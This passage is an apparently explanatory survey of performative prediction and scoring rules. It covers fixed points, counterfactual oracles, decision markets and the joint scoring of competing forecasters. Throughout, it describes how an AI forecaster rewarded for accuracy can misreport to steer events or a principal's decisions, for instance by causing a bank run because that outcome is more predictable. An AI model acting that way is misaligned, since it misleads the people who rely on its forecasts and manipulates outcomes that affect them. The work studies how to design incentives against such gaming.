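Later proposals keep the guardrail but change how it judges danger. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes blocking an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high, or if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single predictor trained to approximate the weighted average over theories. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. A cautious theory with little weight can no longer block an action on its own, so in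 the example above the guardrail would use the 5% figure.

The 2026 safety theorem therefore depends on training being unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. It bounds that probability by multiplying two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. Nobody can compute either directly in practice. The researchers expect the first to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. In their example, a mental-health chatbot would have to get past the guardrail 100 times with each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a predictor with a hidden aim could make all the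 errors for the same reason.

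## Forecasts that change the event they describe

Medians, earned weights and vetoes limit how much a false report can distort the combined forecast. They don't help when the combined forecast changes the event, as when the testers relax after an optimistic forecast. Researchers call this kind of forecast a performative prediction. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy can use one to make the event more predictable.

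Let p be the published forecast and f(p) the probability of the event once people have read it. If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same for every p. The slope of f measures the forecast's influence. With a slope of 0.5, raising the forecast by 10 percentage points raises the event's probability by 5. The forecast is still correct after people have reacted if f(p) = p, which is called a fixed point.

### Whether a correct forecast exists

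The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a forecast affects what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the formal replies made in 1954 by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and by Herbert Simon, who studied elections. They argued that a forecaster can in principle find a prediction that equals the outcome it causes.

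Their proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but the argument for a single probability is short. Since f(0) cannot be below 0 and f(1) cannot be above 1, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, where forecast and probability are equal, and ends on or below it. If f is continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the probability jump, the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem extends this result to any number of outcomes.

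The proof doesn't locate the fixed point. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that finding it requires knowing f, including how much people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different f and so a different correct forecast.

If f jumps, there may be no correct forecast. In a simplified version of their Covid-19 example, Boeken and colleagues assume that the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds one half. Any forecast above one half then prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast allows it. There is a correct answer again if forecasters are asked separately what would happen with and without distancing. However, Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can still reward a false answer. Hudson addresses this problem by scoring competing forecasters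 against one another.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence events. This is compatible with the outbreak example because Perdomo uses a weaker standard of accuracy, outcome indistinguishability, which requires only that forecasts pass a set of statistical tests. For example, a forecaster could switch at random between 0.50 and 0.51 over many outbreaks. About half of the outbreaks would then become large, so the forecasts would be right on average, although each would be badly wrong about its own outbreak. Perdomo also shows that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable.

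There can also be several correct forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. An honest forecaster could make a run unlikely or very likely, and the forecast would be accurate either way.

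### How a wrong forecast can score best

Suppose that f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. The event has a 20% chance if the published forecast is 0 and a 70% chance if it is 1, and the only fixed point is 0.4. The expected quadratic loss has the same two parts as before, with f(p) in place of the forecaster's belief:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Published forecast | True probability | Penalty for misreporting | Loss from uncertainty | Total |
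|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The total simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p, so the best report is 0. The forecaster announces that the event cannot happen while knowing that it has a 20% chance. This misreport adds 0.04 to the total, but it also makes the event more predictable, which lowers the total by 0.08.

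Logarithmic loss gives a report of 0 an infinite penalty if the event happens, but honest reporting is still not the best strategy. The best report under this loss is about 0.18, which produces a true probability of 0.29.

The same thing happens near almost any fixed point. Moving the forecast a small distance d away from the fixed point incurs a misreporting penalty proportional to d², but the gain from a more predictable event is proportional to d, which is much larger when d is small. The forecaster therefore benefits from a small misreport in the right direction. The exceptions are a fixed point where f is flat, so that a small change in the forecast has no effect, and one at the top of the dome described earlier (0.5 for the quadratic and logarithmic rules), where a small change in the true probability hardly affects the event's predictability.

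Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for any smooth, strictly proper score. If f is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report. The theorem doesn't show how often real forecasts have this problem, because its assumptions exclude exactly flat functions, which describe forecasts with no influence on the event, such as weather forecasts. For those forecasts, an honest report is still the best one.

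In the bank-run example, the fixed points 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected quadratic loss of 0.09, so an honest forecaster would have no reason to prefer either. But an AI system that only minimised its expected loss would do better by reporting that a run is certain, which would make the true probability 94.6% and the expected loss 0.054. The best report at the other end, about 0.03, has an expected loss of 0.078. The scoring rule is symmetric between "run" and "no run", but this system would choose to cause a run because readers happen to react slightly more predictably at that end.

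### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues also limit the size of the misreport. For two outcomes, the limit depends on the forecast's influence and on the dome, which is the graph of an honest forecaster's expected loss:

error ≤ influence × (slope of the dome ÷ curvature of the dome),

with everything measured at the best report and taken as a positive number. To derive it, note that the expected loss from publishing p is the height, at the true probability f(p), of the straight line that touches the dome at p. Moving p changes this height in two ways: the line tilts, by an amount that depends on the curvature, and f(p) moves along the line, by an amount that depends on the influence and the slope. At the best report the two effects cancel, unless the report is already at 0 or 1.

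For the quadratic rule, the dome is p(1 − p), and the error is at most the influence times the distance of p from 0.5, so it never exceeds half the influence. In the worked example, that limit is 0.25 and the actual error is 0.20. For the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times the influence.

If the absolute slope of f never exceeds some number L below 1, f has only one fixed point, and the best report's distance from it is at most the error divided by 1 − L. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1. For example, if the true probability is 0.024 + 0.97p up to a maximum of 0.8, the only fixed point is 0.8, where the loss is 0.16. Reporting 0 makes the true probability 0.024 and reduces the loss to 0.024. The forecaster has then made a likely event very unlikely, with an error so small that a check of past accuracy would probably not detect it.

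A different score can reduce the error. If the dome's curvature is K times its slope everywhere, the error is at most the influence divided by K. An exponential score has this property, so for two outcomes the principal can make the error as small as it likes. But the cost of a given misreport then grows exponentially with the true probability. Limiting the error to 0.01 when the influence is 0.5 requires a K of 50. If a small misreport then costs the forecaster one cent when the true probability is 0.25, the same misreport costs about $720 million when it is 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with such a tight guarantee has this kind of imbalance. They warn that an AI system trained with such a score might forecast poorly wherever misreports cost it little.

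The exponential score also favours one outcome. In the bank-run example, it would lead the forecaster to report a value near 0.9, or near 0.1 if the principal used the score's mirror image instead. The principal could use this to prevent a run, but it would have to decide in advance which outcome it wants, as with the bonus for shipping on time.

For three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts lie on a line, and the score can be steep along all of it. With three, they form a triangle, and the score has contour lines along which its value stays the same. Moving the forecast along a contour incurs little penalty, because the direction of the score's slope barely changes. The proof constructs a reaction in which this move shifts the true probabilities towards a better score. The unavoidable error grows at least in proportion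 to the influence, but the proven minimum is only about 0.013 times the influence when the influence is weak, so the theorem leaves room for a score that works fairly well.

The principal can avoid the problem if it can observe the event more than once under the same forecast. Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the loss from uncertainty and subtracting it, which leaves only the penalty for misreporting. Suppose the event happens in a share s of n independent cases. The forecaster's penalty is

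(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1),

and its expected value is exactly (p − f(p))². Two cases are enough. In the worked example, a report of 0 now has an expected penalty of 0.04 and a report of 0.4 has none. All three fixed points in the bank-run example would score equally well, so the forecaster would have no reason to choose between them. But a bank run happens once, and the method needs repeated events with the same underlying probability.

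Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors might be without such remedies. With two outcomes, a linear f and an influence of up to 0.5, the worst errors matched the theoretical limit. They then generated 1,000 random linear reactions with five outcomes and scored the forecasts with the quadratic rule; 948 of these runs finished. The average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. Errors above 5 to 10 per cent were common.

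These reactions were strong, with an average influence of about 0.56 based on the fitted lines in the paper. The true probabilities could therefore move by more than half as much as the forecast. Few published forecasts are likely to have that much effect. With an influence of 0.1, the quadratic rule's error for a two-outcome event is at most 0.05. In the five-outcome runs, the position of the fixed point mattered even more than the influence, and errors were usually larger when the fixed point was far from equal probabilities.

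### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and three co-authors distinguished two kinds of good performative prediction. A performatively optimal forecast has the lowest expected loss, taking into account its effect on the event. A performatively stable forecast has the lowest expected loss when the probability it has produced is held fixed. In the worked example, a forecast of 0 is optimal but not stable, because it produces a true probability of 0.2, and a report of 0.2 would then score better. The stable forecast is 0.4. Under a strictly proper score, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

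Repeated retraining can lead to a stable forecast. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.8, observes the event over many cases, publishes the frequency it finds, and repeats this. The forecasts are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and so on, and their distance from 0.4 halves each time. The forecasts converge whenever the slope of f stays below 1 in absolute value. If f(p) = 1 − p, a first forecast of 0.2 leads to alternating forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 that never converge.

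Training by gradient descent can have the same result, depending on whether it accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. If each step improves the forecast for the outcome that occurred and ignores this effect, training moves towards a fixed point. If training instead tries out different forecasts and reinforces those that scored well, it moves towards the optimal forecast, because the scores already include the effect.

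No-regret learners, whose average regret shrinks to zero, also end up making accurate forecasts if one measures regret suitably. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the learner with an expert who sees each published forecast p and reports f(p). Under quadratic loss, this expert's expected advantage per round is the misreporting penalty, (p − f(p))², so the learner's average regret can shrink to zero only if its average error does. In the worked example, a learner that kept publishing 0 would lose 0.20 a round on average and the expert 0.16, so the learner's regret would grow by 0.04 a round. If regret instead accounts for what each alternative forecast would have caused, low regret leads to the optimal forecast.

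This comparison is stricter than the usual one with the best single component, because a Bayesian mixture may match its best component even when every component is wrong about how people will react. The guarantee carries over only if some component predicts the reaction well.

Prediction markets come close to a fixed point when each trader has little influence on the forecast. In the model used by Oesterheld and colleagues, the market forecast is a weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader receives a proper score for their own report. A trader with 1% of the weight has only 1% of the market's influence on the event, so the limit on that trader's error shrinks by a factor of 100. In the worked example, with equally weighted traders and quadratic scores, the market forecast is 0 with one trader, 0.30 with two, 0.389 with ten and 0.399 with a hundred.

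This result can fail when one trader has a large weight. If one trader has half the weight and 50 others have 1% each, the market forecast is 0.36 and the true probability is 0.38. The small traders each report 0.38, so anyone who could see their reports would do better to use those than the market price. But if everybody did that, people would react to the small traders' reports instead of the price, and the calculation would no longer apply. The model also leaves out traders who can act on the event directly.

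Neither small traders nor these learners have a reason to steer towards a particular fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than having an AI system select the most predictable future. The fixed point they reach depends on where they start and on details of the process, and a learner may alternate between several. In the bank-run example, repeated updating leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it.

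A panel member with a stake in the run could exploit this. Suppose the newspaper's first forecast is the average of the panel's reports, and each later forecast is the probability that the previous one produced. If the average is 0.58, the forecasts fall towards 0.1. If a member with 5% of the weight reports 1 instead of 0.4, the average rises to 0.61, and after 24 updates the forecast passes 0.89. No published forecast differs from the probability it produces by more than about 0.022, so the newspaper would look very accurate even though one false report had made a run very likely.

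### Asking what would happen if nobody read the forecast

Some proposals ask forecasters for the probability the event had before the forecast was published, instead of a fixed point. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds an audit to the payment for accuracy, with an expected fine that rises as the report moves away from this original probability. If the payment is strictly proper, no fine makes an exactly honest report the forecaster's best choice unless the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Like the penalty for misreporting, the fine fails because it hardly changes for very small misreports.

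One of Chan's models assumes that the true probability moves towards the forecast. Suppose the original probability is 0.7 and the forecast pulls the true probability halfway towards itself. A forecaster who is paid by the quadratic rule and fined the squared difference between the report and the original probability does best by reporting 0.8. A fine ten times as large reduces the best report to 0.71. Chan solves this by replacing the payment for accuracy with a fixed salary, so that the report affects only the fine and the forecaster does best by reporting the original probability.

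That report may be wrong once people have read it. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts push the probability towards one half, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory seems certain. If the original probability is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the true probability becomes 0.64. The audit must also detect larger misreports more often, which requires evidence about the original probability. Chan adds that nobody knows how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

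Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, obtain an answer unaffected by readers without an audit. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer, which nobody has yet seen.
2. With a small probability, a random device triggers an "erasure". Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and pays the oracle by a proper scoring rule.
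3. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so the answer cannot affect the event in those cases. This satisfies the assumption behind proper scoring rules that a forecast does not change the event, and the oracle's best answer is the event's true probability given that nobody reads the answer. An oracle that wants only this reward gains nothing by manipulating its readers, provided that it cannot manipulate the automatic system.

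The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, getting 1,000 scored answers requires about 100,000 questions. The automatic system must also be able to determine the correct answer after an erasure. For example, users who ask whether a medical treatment works must be willing to test the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

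The larger drawback is that the answer predicts what will happen if nobody reads it. In an experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read the prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for answers that were erased before anyone read them, but not for published ones. For a company that would have made 6 without a forecast, the network learns to answer 6, and publishing this answer raises the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for this company would be correct only if it were 10.5.

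When a forecast is meant as a warning, the principal may want to know what would happen if nobody read it. In the outbreak example, no published forecast is correct, but the counterfactual oracle can still give the definite answer that without a forecast people will not distance and the outbreak will be large. If a government acts on that answer and prevents the outbreak, the warning has served its purpose.

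The design removes the stake that the score creates, but it does much less about an outside stake. Suppose the company used it with the manager who believes the chance of shipping on time is 0.3 and reports 0.9 to protect the project. If the company paid $1,000 times one minus the quadratic loss for every answer, this misreport would cost the manager an expected $360. If it scored only one answer in 100, the expected cost would be $3.60, and the company would read the false report the other 99 times. Making the rare payments 100 times as large would restore the $360, but a manager with more than $360 at stake would still lie.

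## Forecasts used to choose an action

When a forecast changes an event only because the principal acts on it, the principal can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate forecast for each action. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2026) gives numbers that fit the earlier outbreak example: an 80% chance if the government does nothing and a 25% chance if it intervenes. No single forecast was correct in that example, but this pair is correct whatever the government does. The IPCC, the United Nations climate panel, likewise forecasts temperatures separately for each emissions scenario.

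The method works only if the forecast affects the event through the action alone. Suppose the software company asks for the chance of shipping on time with and without contractors. If a pessimistic forecast also makes the testers work harder, it affects the date by a second route, and even the forecast for "with contractors" can turn out wrong because it was made. The company would then have to condition on the testers' effort too. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which things can affect which, a correct forecast is certain to exist exactly when the conditions block every route from the forecast to the event. If any route stays open, people could react in a way that makes every forecast wrong. The researchers admit that the requirement may be hard to justify in practice.

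### How a forecaster can choose the action

The forecaster can still influence which action the principal takes, and an accuracy score can reward this. Othman and Sandholm pointed this out in 2010 with an example that Hudson retells. Adapted to the company, the example is that the chance of shipping on time is 0.5 with contractors and 0.25 without them, and the company chooses whichever option has the higher forecast. The logarithmic score below is the logarithmic loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better.

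| Report with contractors | Report without | Company's choice | Expected logarithmic score | Expected quadratic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.25 (true) | Hire them | −0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 (false) | 0.25 (true) | Carry on without | −0.56 | 0.19 |

The false report halves the chance of shipping on time but improves the forecaster's expected score under both rules. The company never scores the lie, and a check of past accuracy wouldn't reveal it, because the forecast for the chosen action is correct. Wanting a good score is enough reason for the forecaster to do this, even without an outside stake.

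Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule works for a principal who consults one forecaster and always takes the action with the best-looking forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping the outcome labels, such as "on time" and "late", would change nothing. The theorem holds even if a rule only has to lead the principal to the best action, elicit an honest forecast for it, and ensure that lying about the other actions doesn't raise the forecaster's expected score, though it need not lower it.

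The dome described earlier shows why. Under a symmetric rule, an honest forecaster's expected loss peaks at 0.5, so the forecaster prefers a 0.25 chance of shipping on time, while the company prefers 0.5. With only two outcomes, the company can fix this by giving up symmetry. Suppose it pays $1,000 times one minus the quadratic loss, plus the earlier bonus of $1,000 for shipping on time. An honest forecaster then expects $1,250 if the company hires contractors and about $1,060 if it doesn't. But the company has to build its preferences into the payment. Hudson wants a symmetric rule to avoid this, because people find it very hard to specify their values completely enough for an AI system.

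In the table, the forecast for the chosen action is true, but other decision rules can reward a false forecast even for that action. Boeken and colleagues consider a principal who, in the company's terms, hires contractors unless the forecast without them is at least 0.4 and the forecast with them is at most 0.4. Honest reports lead the company to hire contractors, and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.25. Reporting 0.4 for both options keeps the contractors out and lowers the expected loss to 0.21, although both reports are false. Boeken and colleagues prove that for any ordinary proper score under which some events are easier to predict than others, some decision rule rewards false reports in this way. Their theorem is about the worst decision rule, so a score designed for one known rule may still work.

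A forecaster may also steer a decision by leaving something out. The company might ask only about the release date when the contractors would mainly affect security. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) prove in *Decision-Relevant Predictions* that no payment can strictly encourage a single forecaster to name the outcomes that matter for the decision, but payments based on scoring two or more forecasters jointly can.

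### Taking every action with some probability

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, proposed that the principal choose the action partly at random and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Suppose the company takes the option that looks better with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. If it takes the unlikely option, it multiplies the score by 20. The small probability and the large multiplier cancel, so the forecaster expects the same total as if the company could test both options and score both forecasts.

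In the example, honest reports have an expected total loss of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44. Reporting 0.2 for contractors raises the total to 0.53, so lying no longer lowers the expected loss. With random choice but no division, lying would still lower it, from about 0.25 to about 0.20, because the company would carry on without contractors 95% of the time after the lie.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and giving more weight to the questions that are less likely to be chosen.

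They also prove that every action needs a positive probability of being chosen for honest reporting to be best. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the principal will never take, any given report earns them both the same payments with the same probabilities. The same report is therefore best for both, and it can't be honest for both. The proof covers decision markets, in which traders revise the forecasts in turn. With a single forecaster, the principal may rule out an action after certain forecasts, but there are always other forecasts, arbitrarily close to these, after which it can't.

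The drawback is that the company must sometimes take the option it believes is worse. In the example, a 5% chance of carrying on without contractors lowers the overall chance of shipping on time from 50% to 48.75%. A smaller probability makes bad decisions less frequent but the payments more extreme. At one in 1,000, an ordinary payment of up to $1,000 becomes a payment of up to $1 million when the company takes the worse option.

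The principal can read the forecasts before setting the probability of each action, as long as the forecasters believe that every action will remain possible. Hudson doubts that people can make this believable, since few would commit to taking a terrible action at random, and people may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. Training an AI system with very small probabilities would also require very large amounts of data.

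An outside stake can still outweigh the score. Suppose the engineer wants to keep the contractors out, and the company pays up to $1,000 for the accuracy of each forecast. The engineer can reverse the company's choice by reporting slightly less than 0.375 with contractors and slightly more than 0.375 without. Together, these lies cost the engineer an expected $31, so they are worthwhile if avoiding the contractors is worth more than about $35 to the engineer. Reversing the choice costs less when the two options are closer.

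Chen and colleagues describe Craig Boutilier's remedy for experts who care which action the principal takes, when the action doesn't affect the event being forecast. The principal compensates the expert for any loss from the chosen action, which leaves the expert indifferent between actions. To calculate the compensation, the principal must know how much the expert cares about which action is taken.

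### Paying with a share of the result

A principal who refuses to choose at random can give the forecaster a stake in the result. The simplest stake is a fixed share of the profits, which makes the forecaster want the principal to take the best action but doesn't reveal how well the forecaster expects that action to go. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that selling the forecaster shares at a rising price also reveals that expectation.

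Suppose each share pays $1 if the product ships on time. The first share costs one cent, the second two cents, and so on. A forecaster who recommends contractors and believes the chance is then 0.5 will stop at about 50 shares, because the next one would cost about as much as it is worth. The shares cost about $13 in total and pay an expected $25, so the expected profit is about $12. If the company goes without contractors, the forecaster buys about 25 shares and expects a profit of only $3. The forecaster therefore recommends contractors, and the company can infer the forecast of 0.5 from the number of shares bought. Apart from its size, this payment is nearly the same as the quadratic score with an equally large bonus for shipping on time.

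Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, with more than two outcomes, the principal can strictly reward honesty only about the best action and its expected value. Suppose two plans had the same expected value for the company, but the forecaster expected a higher payment from an honest forecast of the first. If the second plan then improved slightly, the company would prefer it, but the forecaster would still recommend the first. The expected payment must therefore be the same for all plans of equal expected value. A payment that also rewarded honesty about, say, the chance of cancellation would break this rule, because it would pay more for predictable plans. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects to earn 1 for a plan that is certain to fail, but only 0.1 for a plan with ten equally likely results, even if nine of them are better than failure.

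This argument relies on plans that are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than some known amount. The principal pays the forecaster the value of the result, on a scale from 0 to 1, plus a strictly proper score multiplied by that known amount. The score is too small to change the forecaster's recommendation, but it still rewards an honest forecast of everything that might follow from the chosen action.

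If the principal overestimates the difference, the problem returns. Suppose shipping on time is worth 1 to the company, shipping late 0.5 and cancellation 0. With contractors, the product has a 52% chance of shipping on time and a 48% chance of cancellation, so the expected value is 0.52. Without them it will certainly ship late, which is worth 0.5. An honest forecaster's expected quadratic score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.75 with contractors and 1 without.

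| Weight on the accuracy score | Expected payment with contractors | Expected payment without |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

With the larger weight, the forecaster does better by steering the company to the worse but more predictable plan.

Chen and colleagues also studied payments for a recommendation. They proved that a payment can make it best for the forecaster to recommend the action the principal prefers exactly when a convex function can represent the principal's preferences. This is always possible for a principal who maximises expected value. With such a payment, the principal can follow the recommendation every time.

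This kind of payment has further drawbacks when used with a panel. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that if any member's information might change the decision, no member may hold a position that gains when the project fails. The company also cannot pay members according to how far they move its forecast, as a prediction market does. A member whose information turns out to be useless must still expect a positive payment.

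The shares must also outweigh any outside stake. If hiring contractors would cost the engineer $10,000, a fixed share has to pay more than $40,000 for shipping on time, because hiring them raises the chance of doing so by only 25 percentage points. Like the bonus, the method requires the principal to measure how good the result was. Hudson adds that some outcomes could change what the principal values or prevent the principal from reporting it honestly.

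Payment by results is easier when the action doesn't affect the event. If the company is deciding when to advertise, it will see the release date whichever plan it chooses, so it can calculate how well the adviser's plan would have worked, even if it followed another, and pay accordingly. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) gives a general form of this score. The score doesn't work for the choice about contractors, because the company never sees the result of the plan it rejects.

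### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues' other solution, a divergence score, doesn't require the principal to state its preferences. It applies the earlier penalty for repeated events, (s − r)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1), to each action separately. Here r is the forecast for an action, n is the number of times the principal took it, and s is the share of those times that the event happened. Because the penalty leaves out the loss from uncertainty, the forecaster gains no advantage when the principal takes an easily predicted action.

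The principal averages these penalties over all cases, so each action counts in proportion to how often the principal took it. The table shows the penalties for two forecasts when the principal took an action four times and the true probability of the event is 0.5.

| Times the event happened | Chance of this | Penalty for forecasting 0.5 | Penalty for forecasting 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
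| 1 | 4/16 | 0 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 6/16 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.09 |

A correct forecast can be penalised through bad luck, and a wrong one can earn a small reward, but a forecaster who maximises expected payment cares only about the average. The researchers give a similar formula for quantities such as temperature. Their simulations, with 2 to 46 cases, confirmed that the estimate for yes-or-no events was right on average. Inserting the observed frequencies directly into the divergence, or into Chen and colleagues' reweighted score, gave biased results in small samples.

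The method needs repeated cases. A hospital that uses one set of forecasts to choose treatments for many similar patients could collect them, but a company releasing one product could not. If the principal takes an action only once, the formula divides by zero. With 100 cases and a 5% chance of taking a particular action in each, the principal takes it fewer than twice about 4% of the time.

The divergence score removes the reward for steering the company away from contractors, but it doesn't penalise steering. If the company always takes the better-looking option, honest reports have an expected penalty of zero. So does reporting 0.2 for contractors, because the company then scores only the other forecast, which is correct. An engineer with even a slight outside reason to avoid contractors could therefore lie without increasing their expected penalty.

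Giving every action some probability makes honesty strictly best, but the expected penalty for lying about a rare action is small. If the company hires contractors in 5% of cases after the false report, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.0045, or $4.50 at $1,000 per unit. Under Chen and colleagues' score, the same lie costs $90 because their score gives rare actions more weight.

Trying every action also helps a forecaster who is honest but starts with wrong estimates. In the earlier example, where the forecast changed the event, each round of retraining only halved the error. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round is enough with conditional forecasts if there is sufficient data, every action has some chance of being chosen, and the forecast affects the event only through the action. If some actions are never tried, a mistake can last indefinitely. Suppose a model wrongly estimates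 0.2 with contractors and correctly estimates 0.25 without them. A company that always follows the higher forecast never hires contractors, so it never collects the data that would correct the model.

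## Scoring forecasters against one another

With a single forecaster, the company had to choose partly at random, put a value on each result, or collect many similar cases. Hudson shows that the company can avoid all three by using two or more forecasters and paying each for being more accurate than the others.

Hudson's joint score for each forecaster is

own score for the action taken − average of the other forecasters' scores for that action.

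The scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters and quadratic loss, if the true chance is p and the reports are r₁ and r₂, the first forecaster's expected score is

[(r₂ − p)² + p(1 − p)] − [(r₁ − p)² + p(1 − p)] = (r₂ − p)² − (r₁ − p)².

Scoring forecasters against one another cancels the term p(1 − p), which gave forecasters better scores when outcomes were more predictable. An action with a more predictable outcome improves both forecasters' accuracy by the same amount, so neither gains from steering the company towards it.

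The company also needs a rule for choosing an action when the forecasters disagree. Under Hudson's optimistic rule, it judges each action by its most favourable forecast and takes the action that looks best. Suppose the engineer and the tester both know that the chance of shipping on time is 0.5 with contractors and 0.25 without them.

| Engineer's reports (with, without) | Tester's reports (with, without) | Company's choice | Engineer's expected score | Tester's expected score |
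|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Hire them | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | Hire them | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | Carry on without | −0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | Carry on without | 0 | 0 |

A single forecaster gained by falsely reporting 0.2 for contractors. With two forecasters, if only the engineer tells this lie, the tester's honest report is enough to get the contractors hired, and the engineer loses 0.09. If both lie, as in the last row, neither loses anything, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth.

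### Why one honest member is enough

Hudson's main theorem concerns equilibria, meaning sets of reports from which no forecaster can gain by changing only their own. It assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the company then takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and every forecaster reports honestly about that action. The proof has three steps:

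1. Everyone expects a score of exactly zero. Forecasters who report honestly about every action do at least as well as the others whichever action the company takes, so nobody has to accept less than zero. Since the scores add up to zero, nobody can expect more.
2. No action wins because of an exaggerated forecast. Suppose the company takes an action because one forecaster has made it look better than the best action really is. Another forecaster can report honestly about that action without changing the choice, because the company still uses the exaggerated forecast. The honest forecaster then outscores the exaggerator and expects more than zero, which contradicts step 1.
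3. Nobody understates the best action. If somebody did, another forecaster could report honestly about it. No other action looks better, so the company would take it, and the honest forecaster would again expect more than zero.

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single forecaster. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score can achieve the result for every possible set of preferences only if it has the form above, apart from an added term that depends only on the other forecasters' reports. Developers are therefore unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

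A company that doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast whenever its forecasters disagree can average the forecasts instead. This also works if the company maximises expected value, but Hudson proves it only for two forecasters. Suppose the true chances are 0.7 with contractors and 0.6 without, but both forecasters report 0.05 and 0.6. If one of them switches to 0.7 and 0.1, the averages become 0.375 and 0.35, so the company hires contractors and the forecaster who switched gains 0.42.

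With three forecasters, the same lie can persist. The other two forecasters' reports add up to 0.1 with contractors and 1.2 without. Even if the third reported 1 and 0, the totals would be 1.1 and 1.2, so no single forecaster can get the contractors hired or gain by trying. Hudson shows that the result holds again if groups of forecasters can coordinate, since two of the three could correct the lie together and profit from it. The company can also follow the advice of one forecaster picked at random.

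Honesty about the actions the company rejects is harder to guarantee. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about these actions, but a large error is risky because a rival can exploit it. If the tester's report for "without contractors" is far too low, the engineer can claim slightly more than 0.5 for that option, get it chosen and outscore the tester. When the true chances are 0.5 for the chosen option and 0.25 for the rejected one, logarithmic scores rule out reports below about 0.08 for the rejected option, while quadratic scores allow a report as low as 0.

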